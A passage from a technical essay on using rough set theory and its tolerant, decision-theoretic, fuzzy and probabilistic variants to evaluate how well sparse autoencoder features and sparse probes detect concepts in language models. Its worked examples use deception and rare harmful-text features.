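It is easy to find one reduct by dropping features one at a time and restoring any whose removal changes γ. *A new type of judgement theorems for attribute characters in information system* (2013) describes another procedure, by Yao and Zhao, that works on the matrix. Whenever one entry contains another, the procedure replaces the larger with the smaller. It then takes an entry, keeps one of its features and deletes its other features from the whole matrix. These steps repeat until every entry has a single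 feature.

In the eight-input table, suppose the analyst starts with the entry {*a*, *c*}. Keeping *a* leads to {*a*, *b*} or {*a*, *d*}, depending on the next choice. Keeping *c* deletes *a* everywhere, which forces *d* and gives {*c*, *d*}. So the features the analyst reports depend on an arbitrary first step.

Finding the smallest reduct is much harder. Komorowski and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large table. A fast method would also solve a large class of other problems thought to be intractable. Listing all the reducts and picking the shortest is impractical too, because *m* features can have as many reducts as there are ways to choose half of them, which is 6 for four features and 184,756 for twenty. For the 16,384 features of a small sparse autoencoder, the maximum has nearly 5,000 digits.

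People therefore use shortcuts, such as a greedy search. It starts with no features, adds whichever one raises γ most, and continues until γ equals γ(*C*). A last pass drops any feature that later additions have made unnecessary. In the eight-input table, *a* settles three inputs by itself, *c* and *d* settle two each, and *b* settles one. The search takes *a*, then either *b* or *d*, and stops, so it never finds {*c*, *d*}, which is just as small.

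With real features, the search may have no basis for choosing the first one. Nearly every on/off feature, taken alone, makes both false alarms and misses, so all the candidates may tie at a dependency degree of 0. Rasouli and Karamikabir (2025), in *Expected Confidence Dependency*, criticise the dependency degree for this insensitivity and replace it with a measure of how consistently each block is labelled, averaged over all blocks.

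Another remedy is to count the pairs that a feature separates. The invented "deception" feature, which fired on 80 of 100 lies and 40 of 900 other texts, separates 80 × 860 + 20 × 40 = 69,600 of the 90,000 pairs of a lie and a non-lie, or 77%. A greedy search can therefore start, adding at each step the feature that separates the most remaining pairs.

### Sparse probing

Interpretability researchers also search for a few features that identify a concept. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most *k* neurons. They tested over 100 concepts in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Choosing the best *k* neurons is also NP-hard, so they mostly used heuristics, with an exact method for small *k*.

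One of their cases resembles a reduct with several members. They found three neurons in the same layer that fire on the phrase "social security". Each also fires on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. A researcher who scored the neurons one at a time would have rated all three as poor detectors.

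If a probe that reads only on/off features makes no mistakes, its *k* features must contain a reduct, because the probe gives the same answer for every text in a block, so every block must be pure. A reduct does not guarantee an error-free probe, because a reduct allows any combination of values, while these probes add up weighted activations. For example, a concept that is present when exactly one of two features fires has a reduct of two features, but no weighted sum with a single cut-off can detect it. The probe search also tolerates errors and selects the *k* features that best predict a concept, even if they don't determine the answer for any text with certainty.

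Many probing methods rank features individually, which can produce a poor set. A common ranking uses the difference between a feature's mean activation inside and outside the concept. Counting "fires" as 1 and "silent" as 0 in the eight-input table, this difference is 0.75 for *a*, 0.5 for *c* and *d*, and 0.25 for *b*. The top two may be *a* and *c*, but *c* fires only where *a* does, so the pair still misses input 4. The set {*a*, *b*} decides the concept, even though *b* ranks lowest.

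Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used this ranking to select SAE features for probes on 113 datasets, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. They gave the probes 16 or 128 features and compared them with ordinary classifiers trained on the model's full activations. For each dataset they picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. The SAE probe was picked on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including it among the options slightly lowered the average test score. Probes with more features generally did better. These results are evidence against the idea that a few SAE features contain all the information about a concept in the model's activations, though the ranking ignores overlap between features and may have missed better sets.

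Single features sometimes did very well. Kantamneni and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random example of the concept above a random non-example. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One feature detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but when the researchers translated the test prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A feature that nearly decides a concept in one collection may therefore need to be combined with other features in another.

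Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe can overlook important neurons if other neurons duplicate them in the dataset. They suggest removing the chosen neurons and searching again to find the alternatives. In the eight-input table, removing *a* and *b* after the first search would reveal *c* and *d*.

They also describe an ambiguity that reducts share. A concept may need several features because it is a union, as when separate neurons respond to footballers and to basketball players and together cover "athlete", or because it is an intersection, such as "living female soccer player". The size of a reduct doesn't distinguish these cases, so one has to look at which features fire together.

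### Different training runs, different features

So far the list of candidate features has been fixed, but for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) it depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An SAE has two vectors for each feature, one that detects it and one that adds it back when rebuilding the activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two runs separately for each kind of vector, making the paired vectors as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 would mean the same direction).

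Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the small model Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. Some unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviations in legal citations, and its description scored 0.85 out of 1 in an automatic test, but the feature matched to it in the other run responded to punctuation marks.

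In the eight-input table, suppose one training run produces only *a* and *b*, and another only *c* and *d*. The first run has the single reduct {*a*, *b*}, so both features are in its core and look indispensable, and the same holds for *c* and *d* in the second run. Pooling the two runs gives three reducts and an empty core. A researcher who studied only one run would have a correct result about that run's table, but would not have found a unique way in which the model represents the concept.

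Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report less discouraging results from 96 SAEs on GPT-2. They looked for a close match to each feature in every other run, comparing only the vectors that write features back into the model's activations. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the model's activations, while the unstable ones responded more often to surface details such as fragments of words. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the matching rule was looser and the SAEs were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as SAEs grow.

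The unstable features of different runs also lay in much the same subspaces (limited sets of directions). Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs often divide up a shared region differently, much as {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} divide up the same four inputs. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features to about 8%. The older type of SAE, trained with the λ‖*z*‖₁ penalty, had almost no unstable features but rebuilt the activations less accurately.

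A feature that detects a concept well may not reappear when the SAE is trained on a different amount of data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Yet probes that used a single feature did about as well at every training size. Different features can therefore detect the same concepts about equally well, so a high score does not show that a feature is the only one for its concept.

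The size of the SAE matters too. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. They found that small SAEs are incomplete, because adding certain features from a larger SAE reconstructed activations more accurately, and that the features of large SAEs are often divisible. A second SAE, trained on the vectors of the first, broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people and Germany. These decompositions are approximate, since the second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in those vectors.

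Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have six features, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, because it can then describe every object with one active feature instead of two. Leask and colleagues do not use rough sets, so the calculation here is new. If the inputs are the nine kinds of object, the smallest reducts are as follows.

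| Concept | Six-feature SAE | Nine-feature SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 feature: blue | 3 features: blue circle, blue square, blue triangle |
| Blue square | 2 features: blue, square | 1 feature: blue square |

The size of a concept's reduct can depend on the SAE, so a small reduct doesn't show that the concept is basic to the model. For example, "blue" is simpler than "blue square" in one SAE and more complex in another, though both SAEs describe the same activations. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the SAE size to suit the task. Researchers who report how many features a concept needs should also name the SAE those features came from.

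### The core as a test of indispensability

A feature is in the core if the remaining features settle fewer inputs without it. Checking this takes little computation and doesn't require listing the reducts. The condition is demanding, because when the features together settle every input, a feature is in the core only if some input inside the concept and some input outside it differ only in that feature.

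Redundant features make such pairs rare. Adding an exact copy of a feature removes the original from the core, because any two inputs that differ in one also differ in the other. A partial substitute can have the same effect, as *d* does for *b* in the eight-input table. Once the features determine whether each input falls under the concept, adding another can only lengthen the entries of the matrix, so the core can lose members but not gain any. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature is active instead of a general one on some inputs, is a further complication.

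For one common type of SAE, the core is always empty. Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs keep the 64 largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. Suppose that exactly 64 features fire on every token, and that the table has one row per token and records only whether each feature fires. If a feature fires on one token but not on another, some other feature must fire on the second but not on the first, because both tokens have 64 active features. Two different patterns therefore differ in at least two features, so dropping a single feature never merges two blocks and never lowers γ, whatever the concept. An empty core in such a table results from the SAE's design and gives no information about the concept.

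The test is more informative on a short list of candidates chosen in advance, such as the twenty features whose labels mention deception. If a feature is in the core, the other nineteen cannot replace it on these texts, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Komorowski and colleagues also describe a softer criterion, which favours features that keep appearing in the reducts of many samples drawn from the table. This also weeds out some reducts that arise by chance in a small sample.

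Significance can also be calculated for a group of features, by dropping them all at once. In the eight-input table, each feature alone has a significance of 0. For *a* and *c* together it is 0.75, because *b* and *d* alone settle only two of the eight inputs. For *a* and *b* together it is 0, because *c* and *d* alone decide the concept. The smallest groups with a significance above 0 are {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*}, which are exactly the entries of the discernibility matrix. So even when the core is empty, one can still make a claim about necessity, such as "every set of these features that decides the concept includes *a* or *c*". Groups may also be easier to reproduce than single features, because the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same subspaces.

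## Tolerant, fuzzy and probabilistic versions compared

One wrong label can empty a strict lower approximation, and the dependency degree that defines reducts is equally sensitive to such errors. Wojciech Ziarko's *Variable precision rough set model* (1993) addresses this by letting a block count as settled even if it contains a stated share of exceptions. Fuzzy sets and probability can also grade a partial match between a feature and a concept, but they measure different things.

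### Allowing exceptions in a block

The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) defines the error rate of a block *A* with respect to a concept *X* as the share of the block that lies outside the concept:

err(*A*, *X*) = |*A* ∖ *X*| / |*A*|

A block's error rate is 1 minus its rough membership. For a chosen tolerance β, at least 0 and less than 1/2, a block belongs to the tolerant lower approximation if its error rate is at most β, and to the tolerant upper approximation if its rough membership is greater than β. Setting β to 0 restores Pawlak's definitions.

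A single β treats false alarms and misses as equally serious. Katzberg and Ziarko (1996) generalised the model to two separate bounds. Deer, Verbiest and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Implicator-Conjunctor-Based and Noise-Tolerant Fuzzy Rough Sets*, write these as *l* and *u*, with *l* < *u*. If *r*(*x*) is the rough membership of *x*, then

lower(*X*) = { *x* in *U* : *r*(*x*) ≥ *u* }

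upper(*X*) = { *x* in *U* : *r*(*x*) > *l* }

The feature with four levels of activation had rough memberships of 0.01, 0.20, 0.80 and 1.00, and 63 of its 1,000 texts had the concept. Three choices of thresholds give very different results for it.

| *u* | *l* | Lower approximation | Upper approximation | Accuracy | Texts with the concept that count as settled non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
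| 1 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 19 |

With thresholds of 0.75 and 0.05, the medium and high levels count as inside the concept, the silent level counts as outside, and only the low level remains undecided. The dependency degree rises from 0.02 to 0.95, but six texts without the concept now count as settled members, and nine of the 63 texts with it count as settled non-members. The last row uses Ziarko's single tolerance with β = 0.25. Its accuracy is perfect, yet 19 of those 63 texts count as settled non-members. The feature is the same in all three rows, so a tolerant accuracy means little unless the researcher also reports the thresholds and the errors in each settled region.

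Ziarko's model loses two properties of Pawlak's that matter for grading features, although Ziarko's abstract describes it as keeping the basic mathematical properties. One is that the lower approximation lies inside the concept and the upper approximation contains it. In Pawlak's model, this ensures that the IoU of any sensible detector is at least the approximation accuracy. In Ziarko's model with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.05, a detector that fires on the whole upper approximation has an IoU of 54/109, or 0.495, slightly below the accuracy of 0.5. A detector that fired on the lower approximation and on the 40 low-level texts without the concept would have an IoU of only 0.40.

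More information can also lower the score. Suppose a second feature splits the 30 medium texts into a group of 20, of which 18 have the concept, and a group of ten, of which six do. The rough memberships are now 0.9 and 0.6, so the ten texts move back into the boundary. Accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the dependency degree from 0.95 to 0.94.

*Knowledge Reduction and Discovery based on Demarcation Information* identifies this as a problem for reducts. In the example, the second feature has negative significance because dropping it raises the dependency degree. Searching for a reduct by dropping features one at a time also becomes unsafe, because dropping either of two features might lower the score while dropping both restores it, and the search would stop before trying both.

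*Monotonic variable consistency rough set approaches* proposes measures that avoid this. One such measure appears in *Rough set analysis of classification data with missing values*, which divides the number of non-members in a text's block by the number of non-members in the whole collection:

ε(*x*) = |*B*(*x*) ∖ *X*| / |*U* ∖ *X*|

A text that has the concept enters the lower approximation if its ε is at most a chosen threshold. Adding features can split a block but can't add non-members to any of its parts, and the denominator of ε never changes, so a text that qualifies will continue to qualify. For the medium level, ε is 6/937, or about 0.006.

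### A rare concept and a feature that misses half of it

Harmful requests and deliberate lies are usually a small part of the text a model processes. For example, 1,000 of 100,000 texts might have the concept, and a feature might fire on 550 texts, 500 of which have it.

| | With the concept | Without it | Total | Rough membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 500 | 50 | 550 | 0.909 |
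| Feature silent | 500 | 98,950 | 99,450 | 0.005 |
| All texts | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 |

The feature has a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.65. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.05, the firing block is above the upper threshold and the silent block is below the lower one, so the lower and upper approximations are the same 550 texts. The accuracy and the dependency degree are both 1, and the concept counts as crisp even though the feature misses half of it.

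A lower threshold of 0.05 sounds strict, but it can't detect misses when only 1% of texts have the concept. If π is the share of texts with the concept and *f* is the share on which the feature fires, the false omission rate is

π × (1 − recall) / (1 − *f*)

For a feature that seldom fires, the false omission rate is close to π × (1 − recall), so it stays near or below 0.01 however poor the recall is. A feature that fired on only ten texts, all of them with the concept, would have a recall of 1%, a false omission rate of 0.0099 and an accuracy of 1. Some versions of the model require the concept's overall frequency, π, to lie between the two thresholds. This rules out a lower threshold of 0.05 here but still allows 0.0075, at which the feature that misses half the concept would still pass. Ensuring a recall of at least 90% would require a lower threshold of about 0.001.

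Zhang and Miao (2013) argue in *Two basic double-quantitative rough set models of precision and grade* that a share is incomplete without an absolute count. In their example, a 10% error on a length of 10,000 metres is 1,000 metres, while a 30% error on 100 metres is only 30 metres. Similarly, misses make up a tiny share of the silent block, but there are 500 of them.

The graded rough set is an alternative that uses only counts. For a chosen number *k*, a block belongs to the lower approximation if at most *k* of its members lack the concept, and to the upper approximation if more than *k* have it. With *k* = 50, the firing block is in the lower approximation and both blocks are in the upper one, so the accuracy is 550/100,000, or 0.0055, which reflects the misses. But counts alone fail on small blocks. A block of 40 texts, none of which has the concept, would enter the lower approximation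 because it has only 40 exceptions. Zhang and Miao therefore build models that use both the share and the count.

The monotonic measure ε also measures the misses when applied to the opposite concept. For the silent block as evidence that the concept is absent, ε is the number of missed texts divided by all texts with the concept, which is 500/1,000, or 0.5. This equals 1 minus recall. ε is less suitable for deciding which blocks to accept. A block of 100 texts in which only ten had the concept would have an ε of 90/99,000, or 0.0009, so those ten texts would enter the lower approximation under a threshold of 0.001. For a rare concept, it makes sense to judge accepted blocks by the share of their texts that lack the concept, and rejected blocks by the share of all texts with the concept that they contain.

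### Thresholds derived from costs

Yiyu Yao and colleagues proposed a different way to choose thresholds in 1990, three years before Ziarko's paper. Their decision-theoretic rough sets derive the two thresholds from how serious each kind of error is. The University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* summarises Yao's later practical reading of the three regions, which is to accept the cases in the lower approximation, reject those outside the upper approximation, and defer the decision on those in the boundary.

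Suppose that the deferred texts go to a human reviewer at a cost of 1 each, that a false alarm costs 10, that a miss costs 1,000, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Assume also that the reviewer is always right. For a text in a block with rough membership *p*, the expected costs are

accept: 10 × (1 − *p*)

review: 1

reject: 1,000 × *p*

Accepting costs no more than review when 10(1 − *p*) ≤ 1, which means *p* ≥ 0.9. Rejecting costs no more than review when 1,000*p* ≤ 1, which means *p* ≤ 0.001. Between these values, review is the cheapest choice. In general,

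*u* = 1 − (cost of review / cost of a false alarm)

*l* = cost of review / cost of a miss

If the loss from review is so high that *l* is not below *u*, review has a lower expected loss than both alternatives at no value of *p*, and the boundary disappears.

In the 100,000-text example, the firing block has a rough membership of 0.909 and is still accepted. The silent block's membership of 0.005 is now above the lower threshold, so all 99,450 silent texts move into the boundary and accuracy drops from 1 to 0.0055. Reviewing the silent texts costs 99,450, and the 50 false alarms add 500, for a total of 99,950. Rejecting the silent texts would instead leave 500 misses, which cost 500,000. The feature is therefore useful for confirming the concept, but at these costs all the silent texts still need review.

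Dividing the activations more finely could change that. Suppose 5,000 of the silent texts had weak positive activations below the firing threshold, and 450 of the 500 missed texts were among them. The remaining 94,450 texts would contain only 50 misses, a share of 0.0005, which is low enough to reject them. The total loss would fall to 500 + 5,000 + 50,000 = 55,500. Accuracy would rise to 550/5,550, or 0.10, and the dependency degree to 0.95.

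With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.001, the feature in the 1,000-text table returns to its strict score of 0.02, because the medium level is below 0.9 and the silent level is above 0.001. So the tolerance that raised its score was too large for a user who needs these thresholds.

The costs are often guesses, and Liu, Yao and Li call estimating them a main difficulty in applying the model. In the rare-concept example, the result depends on whether a miss costs more or less than about 199 reviews, because the silent block contains one miss in every 199 texts. Below that figure, rejecting the whole block costs least and the accuracy returns to 1. Someone screening messages for spam and someone screening for plans to make a weapon would both be right to use their own costs, but they would give the same feature opposite grades.

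The grade also depends on how common the concept is. If it were ten times rarer, with 100 texts that have it and the same 99,000 that don't, the feature would fire on 50 texts with the concept and 50 without it. The firing block's rough membership would be 0.5, too low to accept, and the silent block's would be 0.0005, low enough to reject. The best policy would change from accepting the firings and reviewing the rest to reviewing the firings and rejecting the rest. A grade based on decision-theoretic thresholds is therefore best seen as applying to a particular use of a feature on a particular stream of text.

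### Measuring how much a firing changes the odds

A grade that doesn't depend on the concept's frequency would be easier to compare between collections. In *Parameterized rough set model using rough membership and Bayesian confirmation measures*, Greco, Matarazzo and Slowinski (2008) add such a grade to the tolerant model. They combine the ordinary rough membership, which they call absolute, with relative measures of how strongly a text's being in a block supports its having the concept. A block must then pass tests both of what share of its texts have the concept and of whether that share is higher than in the collection as a whole.

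One standard confirmation measure, due to John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, compares how common a block *B* is inside and outside the concept:

(P(*B* | *X*) − P(*B* | not *X*)) / (P(*B* | *X*) + P(*B* | not *X*))

Here P(*B* | *X*) is the share of texts with the concept that fall in the block. The measure is 1 if only texts with the concept fall there, 0 if the block is equally common in both groups, and −1 if only texts without the concept fall there.

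In the rare-concept example, the feature fires on 50% of texts with the concept and 0.05% of texts without it, so firing scores 0.998 as evidence for the concept. The feature is silent on 99.95% of texts without the concept and 50% of texts with it, so silence scores only 0.33 as evidence against the concept. A researcher who required at least 0.9 in both directions would therefore accept the firing block but would not rule out the concept for the silent block. For the feature that fired on only ten texts, silence scores just 0.005.

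These scores stay the same if the concept becomes rarer, as long as the feature fires on the same share of each group, so the absolute membership is still needed. If only one text in 100,000 had the concept, a firing would still score 0.998, but only about one firing in a hundred would be correct.

### Concepts that come in degrees

So far every text has either had the concept or lacked it. But an exaggeration may be somewhat deceptive, and a question about locks may be slightly harmful. Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 for categories of this kind. A fuzzy set *A* gives each text *x* a degree *A*(*x*) from 0 to 1. In Zadeh's original version, one combines degrees by fixed rules:

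degree in "not *A*" = 1 − *A*(*x*)

degree in "*A* or *B*" = max(*A*(*x*), *B*(*x*))

degree in "*A* and *B*" = min(*A*(*x*), *B*(*x*))

A feature's activations can serve as degrees *F*(*x*) if they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The natural fuzzy form of IoU is then the sum of min(*A*(*x*), *F*(*x*)) over all texts, divided by the sum of max(*A*(*x*), *F*(*x*)). Suppose a lie, an exaggeration and an honest remark are deceptive to degrees 1, 0.4 and 0, and their rescaled activations are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The fuzzy IoU is 1.3/1.5, or about 0.87.

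The weak point of the fuzzy IoU is that it depends on how the activations are rescaled. If a researcher divides them by a maximum twice as large, perhaps because one unusual text elsewhere in the collection activated the feature strongly, the three activations become 0.45, 0.2 and 0.05. The fuzzy IoU falls to 0.65/1.45, or 0.45, though the feature still orders the texts the same way. A rescaled activation of 0.4 does not by itself mean that a text is deceptive to degree 0.4. Fuzzy measures are more convincing when the degrees come from a clear rating scale and the researcher uses separate texts to fit the conversion from activations to degrees.

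*A Treatise on Rough Sets* (Pawlak, 2005) repeats Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's illustration of how fuzzy sets and rough sets differ. In a digital image, fuzzy sets correspond to the shades of grey and rough sets to the size of the pixels. A picture can have many shades and large pixels, or only black and white and tiny pixels. Similarly, a concept can have many degrees of membership while the features distinguish its cases poorly, or it can be strictly yes-or-no and still be impossible to decide from the features.

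### Fuzzy-rough sets

Because the two problems can occur together, Dubois and Prade combined the theories in 1990. Their version replaces blocks with a degree of similarity *R*(*x*, *y*), which is 1 if the features don't distinguish *x* from *y* at all and 0 if they distinguish them completely. The concept can also have degrees. Each text then has a degree of membership in each approximation:

lower(*x*) = the minimum over all *y* of max(1 − *R*(*x*, *y*), *A*(*y*))

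upper(*x*) = the maximum over all *y* of min(*R*(*x*, *y*), *A*(*y*))

The lower degree is high only if every text *y* is either unlike *x* or well inside the concept. The upper degree is high if at least one text is both like *x* and well inside the concept. When all similarities and degrees are 0 or 1, and similarity divides the texts into blocks, these formulas reduce to Pawlak's. Deer and colleagues place them in a wider family of formulas with other fuzzy versions of "and" and "if … then", and other kinds of similarity.

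Fuzzy rough sets are attractive for interpretability because a researcher need not cut the activations into levels. *Choquet-Based Fuzzy Rough Sets* (Theerens, Lenz and Cornelis, 2022) uses a similarity that falls steadily as the difference between two values grows. For one feature with activations between 0 and 1, a simple choice is *R*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − |*a*(*x*) − *a*(*y*)|. Suppose 100 lies have an activation of 0.9 and 100 honest texts have an activation of 0.1. Lies belong to the concept to degree 1 and honest texts to degree 0. For a lie, max(1 − *R*, *A*) is 1 for every other lie and 0.8 for every honest text, so its lower degree is the smaller value, 0.8. With these formulas and a yes-or-no concept, a text's lower degree is its distance in activation from the nearest non-member.

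Adding one honest text with an activation of 0.85 puts the nearest non-member only 0.05 away from the lies, and the lower degree of all 100 lies falls from 0.8 to 0.05. This happens because a minimum depends on a single text. In a table of levels, the same text would have affected only one block. Theerens and colleagues give this sensitivity as the reason for replacing the minimum and maximum.

The result is also hard to interpret when the concept has degrees, because different situations can produce the same number. One of these lies could have a lower degree of 0.5 because a half-truth, with a degree of 0.5, has exactly the same activation, or because a plainly honest text has an activation of 0.4. In the first case the feature fails to distinguish a lie from a half-truth, and in the second it separates a lie from an honest text by a moderate distance.

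Deer and colleagues review seven models that aim to tolerate noise. One of the most widely used replaces the minimum with an ordered weighted average. It sorts the values and gives the smallest ones the most weight, but not all of it. Under a common scheme, which Theerens and colleagues describe, the weights rise in equal steps from the largest value to the smallest. With the 101 honest texts, the smallest value gets a weight of 2/102, and the lower degree of the lies falls only from 0.8 to 0.785.

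Theerens and colleagues extend this to weights that depend on the individual text, so that a text with an unreliable label or a high outlier score counts for less. They tested nine ways of computing the lower approximation as classifiers on 18 standard two-class datasets, none of which came from language models. The versions based on ordered weights did best on average. Deleting the texts with the highest outlier scores and then taking the strict minimum did worse, on average, than a softer removal. But when an algorithm used the training data to choose a version for each dataset, the plain minimum was among its most frequent choices. So the strict version is not always too fragile, and a researcher can use separate data to choose between versions.

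Theerens and colleagues prove that only the strict pair of "for all" and "there exists" guarantees that the lower approximation lies inside the upper one for every concept and every division into blocks. Softening loses this guarantee. In an extreme case with 1,000 texts, a block of ten, and a concept that no text has, the strict lower and upper degrees are both 0. With the weights just described, applied to all 1,000 texts, the lower degree for a text in the block is 0.98, while its upper degree is still 0. The 990 texts outside the block satisfy the condition trivially because they are unlike that text, and they outweigh the ten in the block. A high softened score is safe to report only after checking that it doesn't come mostly from texts unrelated to the feature's firings.

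### Why rough membership is a probability

Rough membership is also a number from 0 to 1, so it is easy to mistake for a fuzzy degree. Pawlak describes it as the conditional probability that a text drawn from the block has the concept. In the influenza example, three of the four patients with a fever and no cough had influenza, so each had a rough membership of 0.75. A patient either has influenza or does not, so the 0.75 reflects uncertainty about a fact, and a laboratory test would change it to 0 or 1. Further tests would not change a half-truth's fuzzy degree of 0.5 to 0 or 1, because that degree describes what kind of statement it is.

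The two numbers also combine differently. Pawlak and Skowron (1993), in *Rough membership functions*, point out that one can't in general compute the rough membership of a union or intersection by taking the maximum or minimum of the separate memberships. Suppose a block contains ten texts, of which five are lies and five are harmful. The rough membership is 0.5 for each concept, but it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 for their intersection and from 0.5 to 1 for their union, depending on how many of the lies are harmful.

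| Overlap between the lies and the harmful texts | Rough membership in "lie and harmful" | Rough membership in "lie or harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| The same five texts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two texts in common | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| No texts in common | 0 | 1 |

The minimum and maximum rules would give 0.5 for both combinations in every row, which is correct only in the first. In general, if the memberships are *p* and *q*, all that follows is

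max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ membership in the intersection ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

max(*p*, *q*) ≤ membership in the union ≤ min(1, *p* + *q*)

The difference is clearest for a concept and its opposite. If half of a block's texts are lies, the block's rough membership in "lie and not a lie" is 0, because no text can be both. The fuzzy rule gives min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. That is a defensible description of a half-truth, which is partly deceptive and partly not, but it makes no sense as a probability. A researcher grading features therefore can't calculate the score for "harmful lie" from the scores for "lie" and "harmful", and has to count the texts that have both labels.

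### Calibrated probes and mutual information

Many probes already produce probabilities. Such a probe is calibrated if 80% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.8 have the concept, and likewise for every other value. Rough membership is automatically calibrated on the collection that supplied the counts, because every text in a block receives the fraction of that block's texts that have the concept. A fitted probe computes its probabilities with a formula, so it can also give one to a text whose pattern of activations has never occurred before. That formula may be badly wrong, so its calibration needs checking on separate texts.

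Calibration alone does not show that a feature is good. In the rare-concept example, a probe that gave every text a probability of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would not separate texts that have the concept from texts that lack it. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), reflects both calibration and separation. If each text receives the rough membership of its block, the score is the average of *r*(*x*) × (1 − *r*(*x*)) over all texts.

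For the 1,000-text table, always predicting the overall frequency gives a Brier score of 0.059. The four-level feature reduces it to 0.022. The second feature, which had the same precision, recall and F1 but spread its hits evenly over the levels, reduces it only to 0.034. Like approximation accuracy, the Brier score distinguishes the two features, but it doesn't depend on whether any one block is pure.

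Harding's measure, mutual information, works in a similar way: it is the average drop in uncertainty about the concept once one sees the feature. The uncertainty of a probability *p*, in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

In the rare-concept example, the uncertainty is *H*(0.01), or 0.081 bits, at the start. After one sees whether the feature fires, it averages

0.0055 × *H*(0.909) + 0.9945 × *H*(0.005) = 0.048 bits

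The feature removes 0.033 bits, or 41% of the uncertainty. The feature that fired on only ten texts removes less than 1%. Tolerant accuracy, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.05, gives both features a perfect score.

Neither measure makes the rough-set regions redundant. A figure of 41% doesn't show whether the remaining uncertainty comes from false alarms or misses, but the two rough memberships of 0.909 and 0.005 do. Mutual information also shares a weakness with Pawlak's measures, because meaningless features can maximize it by giving every text its own block.

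### Belief and plausibility

A third probabilistic approach, the theory of evidence developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, gives a range instead of one probability. Belief in a claim is the total weight of the evidence that implies it, and plausibility is the total weight of the evidence that is compatible with it. The connection with rough sets is direct. If each block has a weight equal to its share of the collection, then

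belief in *X* = |lower(*X*)| / |*U*|

plausibility of *X* = |upper(*X*)| / |*U*|

Approximation accuracy is therefore belief divided by plausibility, and the dependency degree is the belief in *X* plus the belief in its opposite. For the strict approximations of the 1,000-text table, belief is 0.02 and plausibility is 1. The true share of texts with the concept, 0.063, lies between them, as it always does when the approximations are strict.

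Syau, Skowron and Lin (2016) study how belief functions relate to an approximate dependency degree in the variable precision model. The range given by the tolerant approximations may not contain the true value. In the rare-concept example, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.05, both ends of the range are 0.0055, little more than half the true share of texts with the concept, which is 0.01.

### What each approach measures

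Pawlak and Skowron write in *Rough sets: Some extensions* (2007) that the main advantage of rough sets is that they need no preliminary information, such as probability distributions or grades of membership. This is true of the strict version, apart from the choice of levels, but each way of making it more useful requires the researcher to choose or estimate something else.

The last column of the following table applies each approach to the feature that catches 500 of 1,000 rare cases with 50 false alarms.

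| Approach | What it measures | What the researcher must supply | Result for the rare concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict approximations | What the feature cannot distinguish | Activation levels | Accuracy 0 |
| Variable precision | What the feature cannot distinguish, apart from tolerated exceptions | Two thresholds | Accuracy 1 with thresholds 0.9 and 0.05 |
| Decision-theoretic thresholds | Uncertainty about a fact, weighed by the cost of errors | Costs of review, false alarms and misses | Accept 550 texts, review 99,450 |
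| Confirmation measures | How much a firing or a silence changes the uncertainty about a fact | A measure and a threshold | 0.998 for firing, 0.33 for silence |
| Fuzzy sets | Degrees in the concept | A degree for each text and a scale for activations | Adds nothing to a yes-or-no label and an on/off feature |
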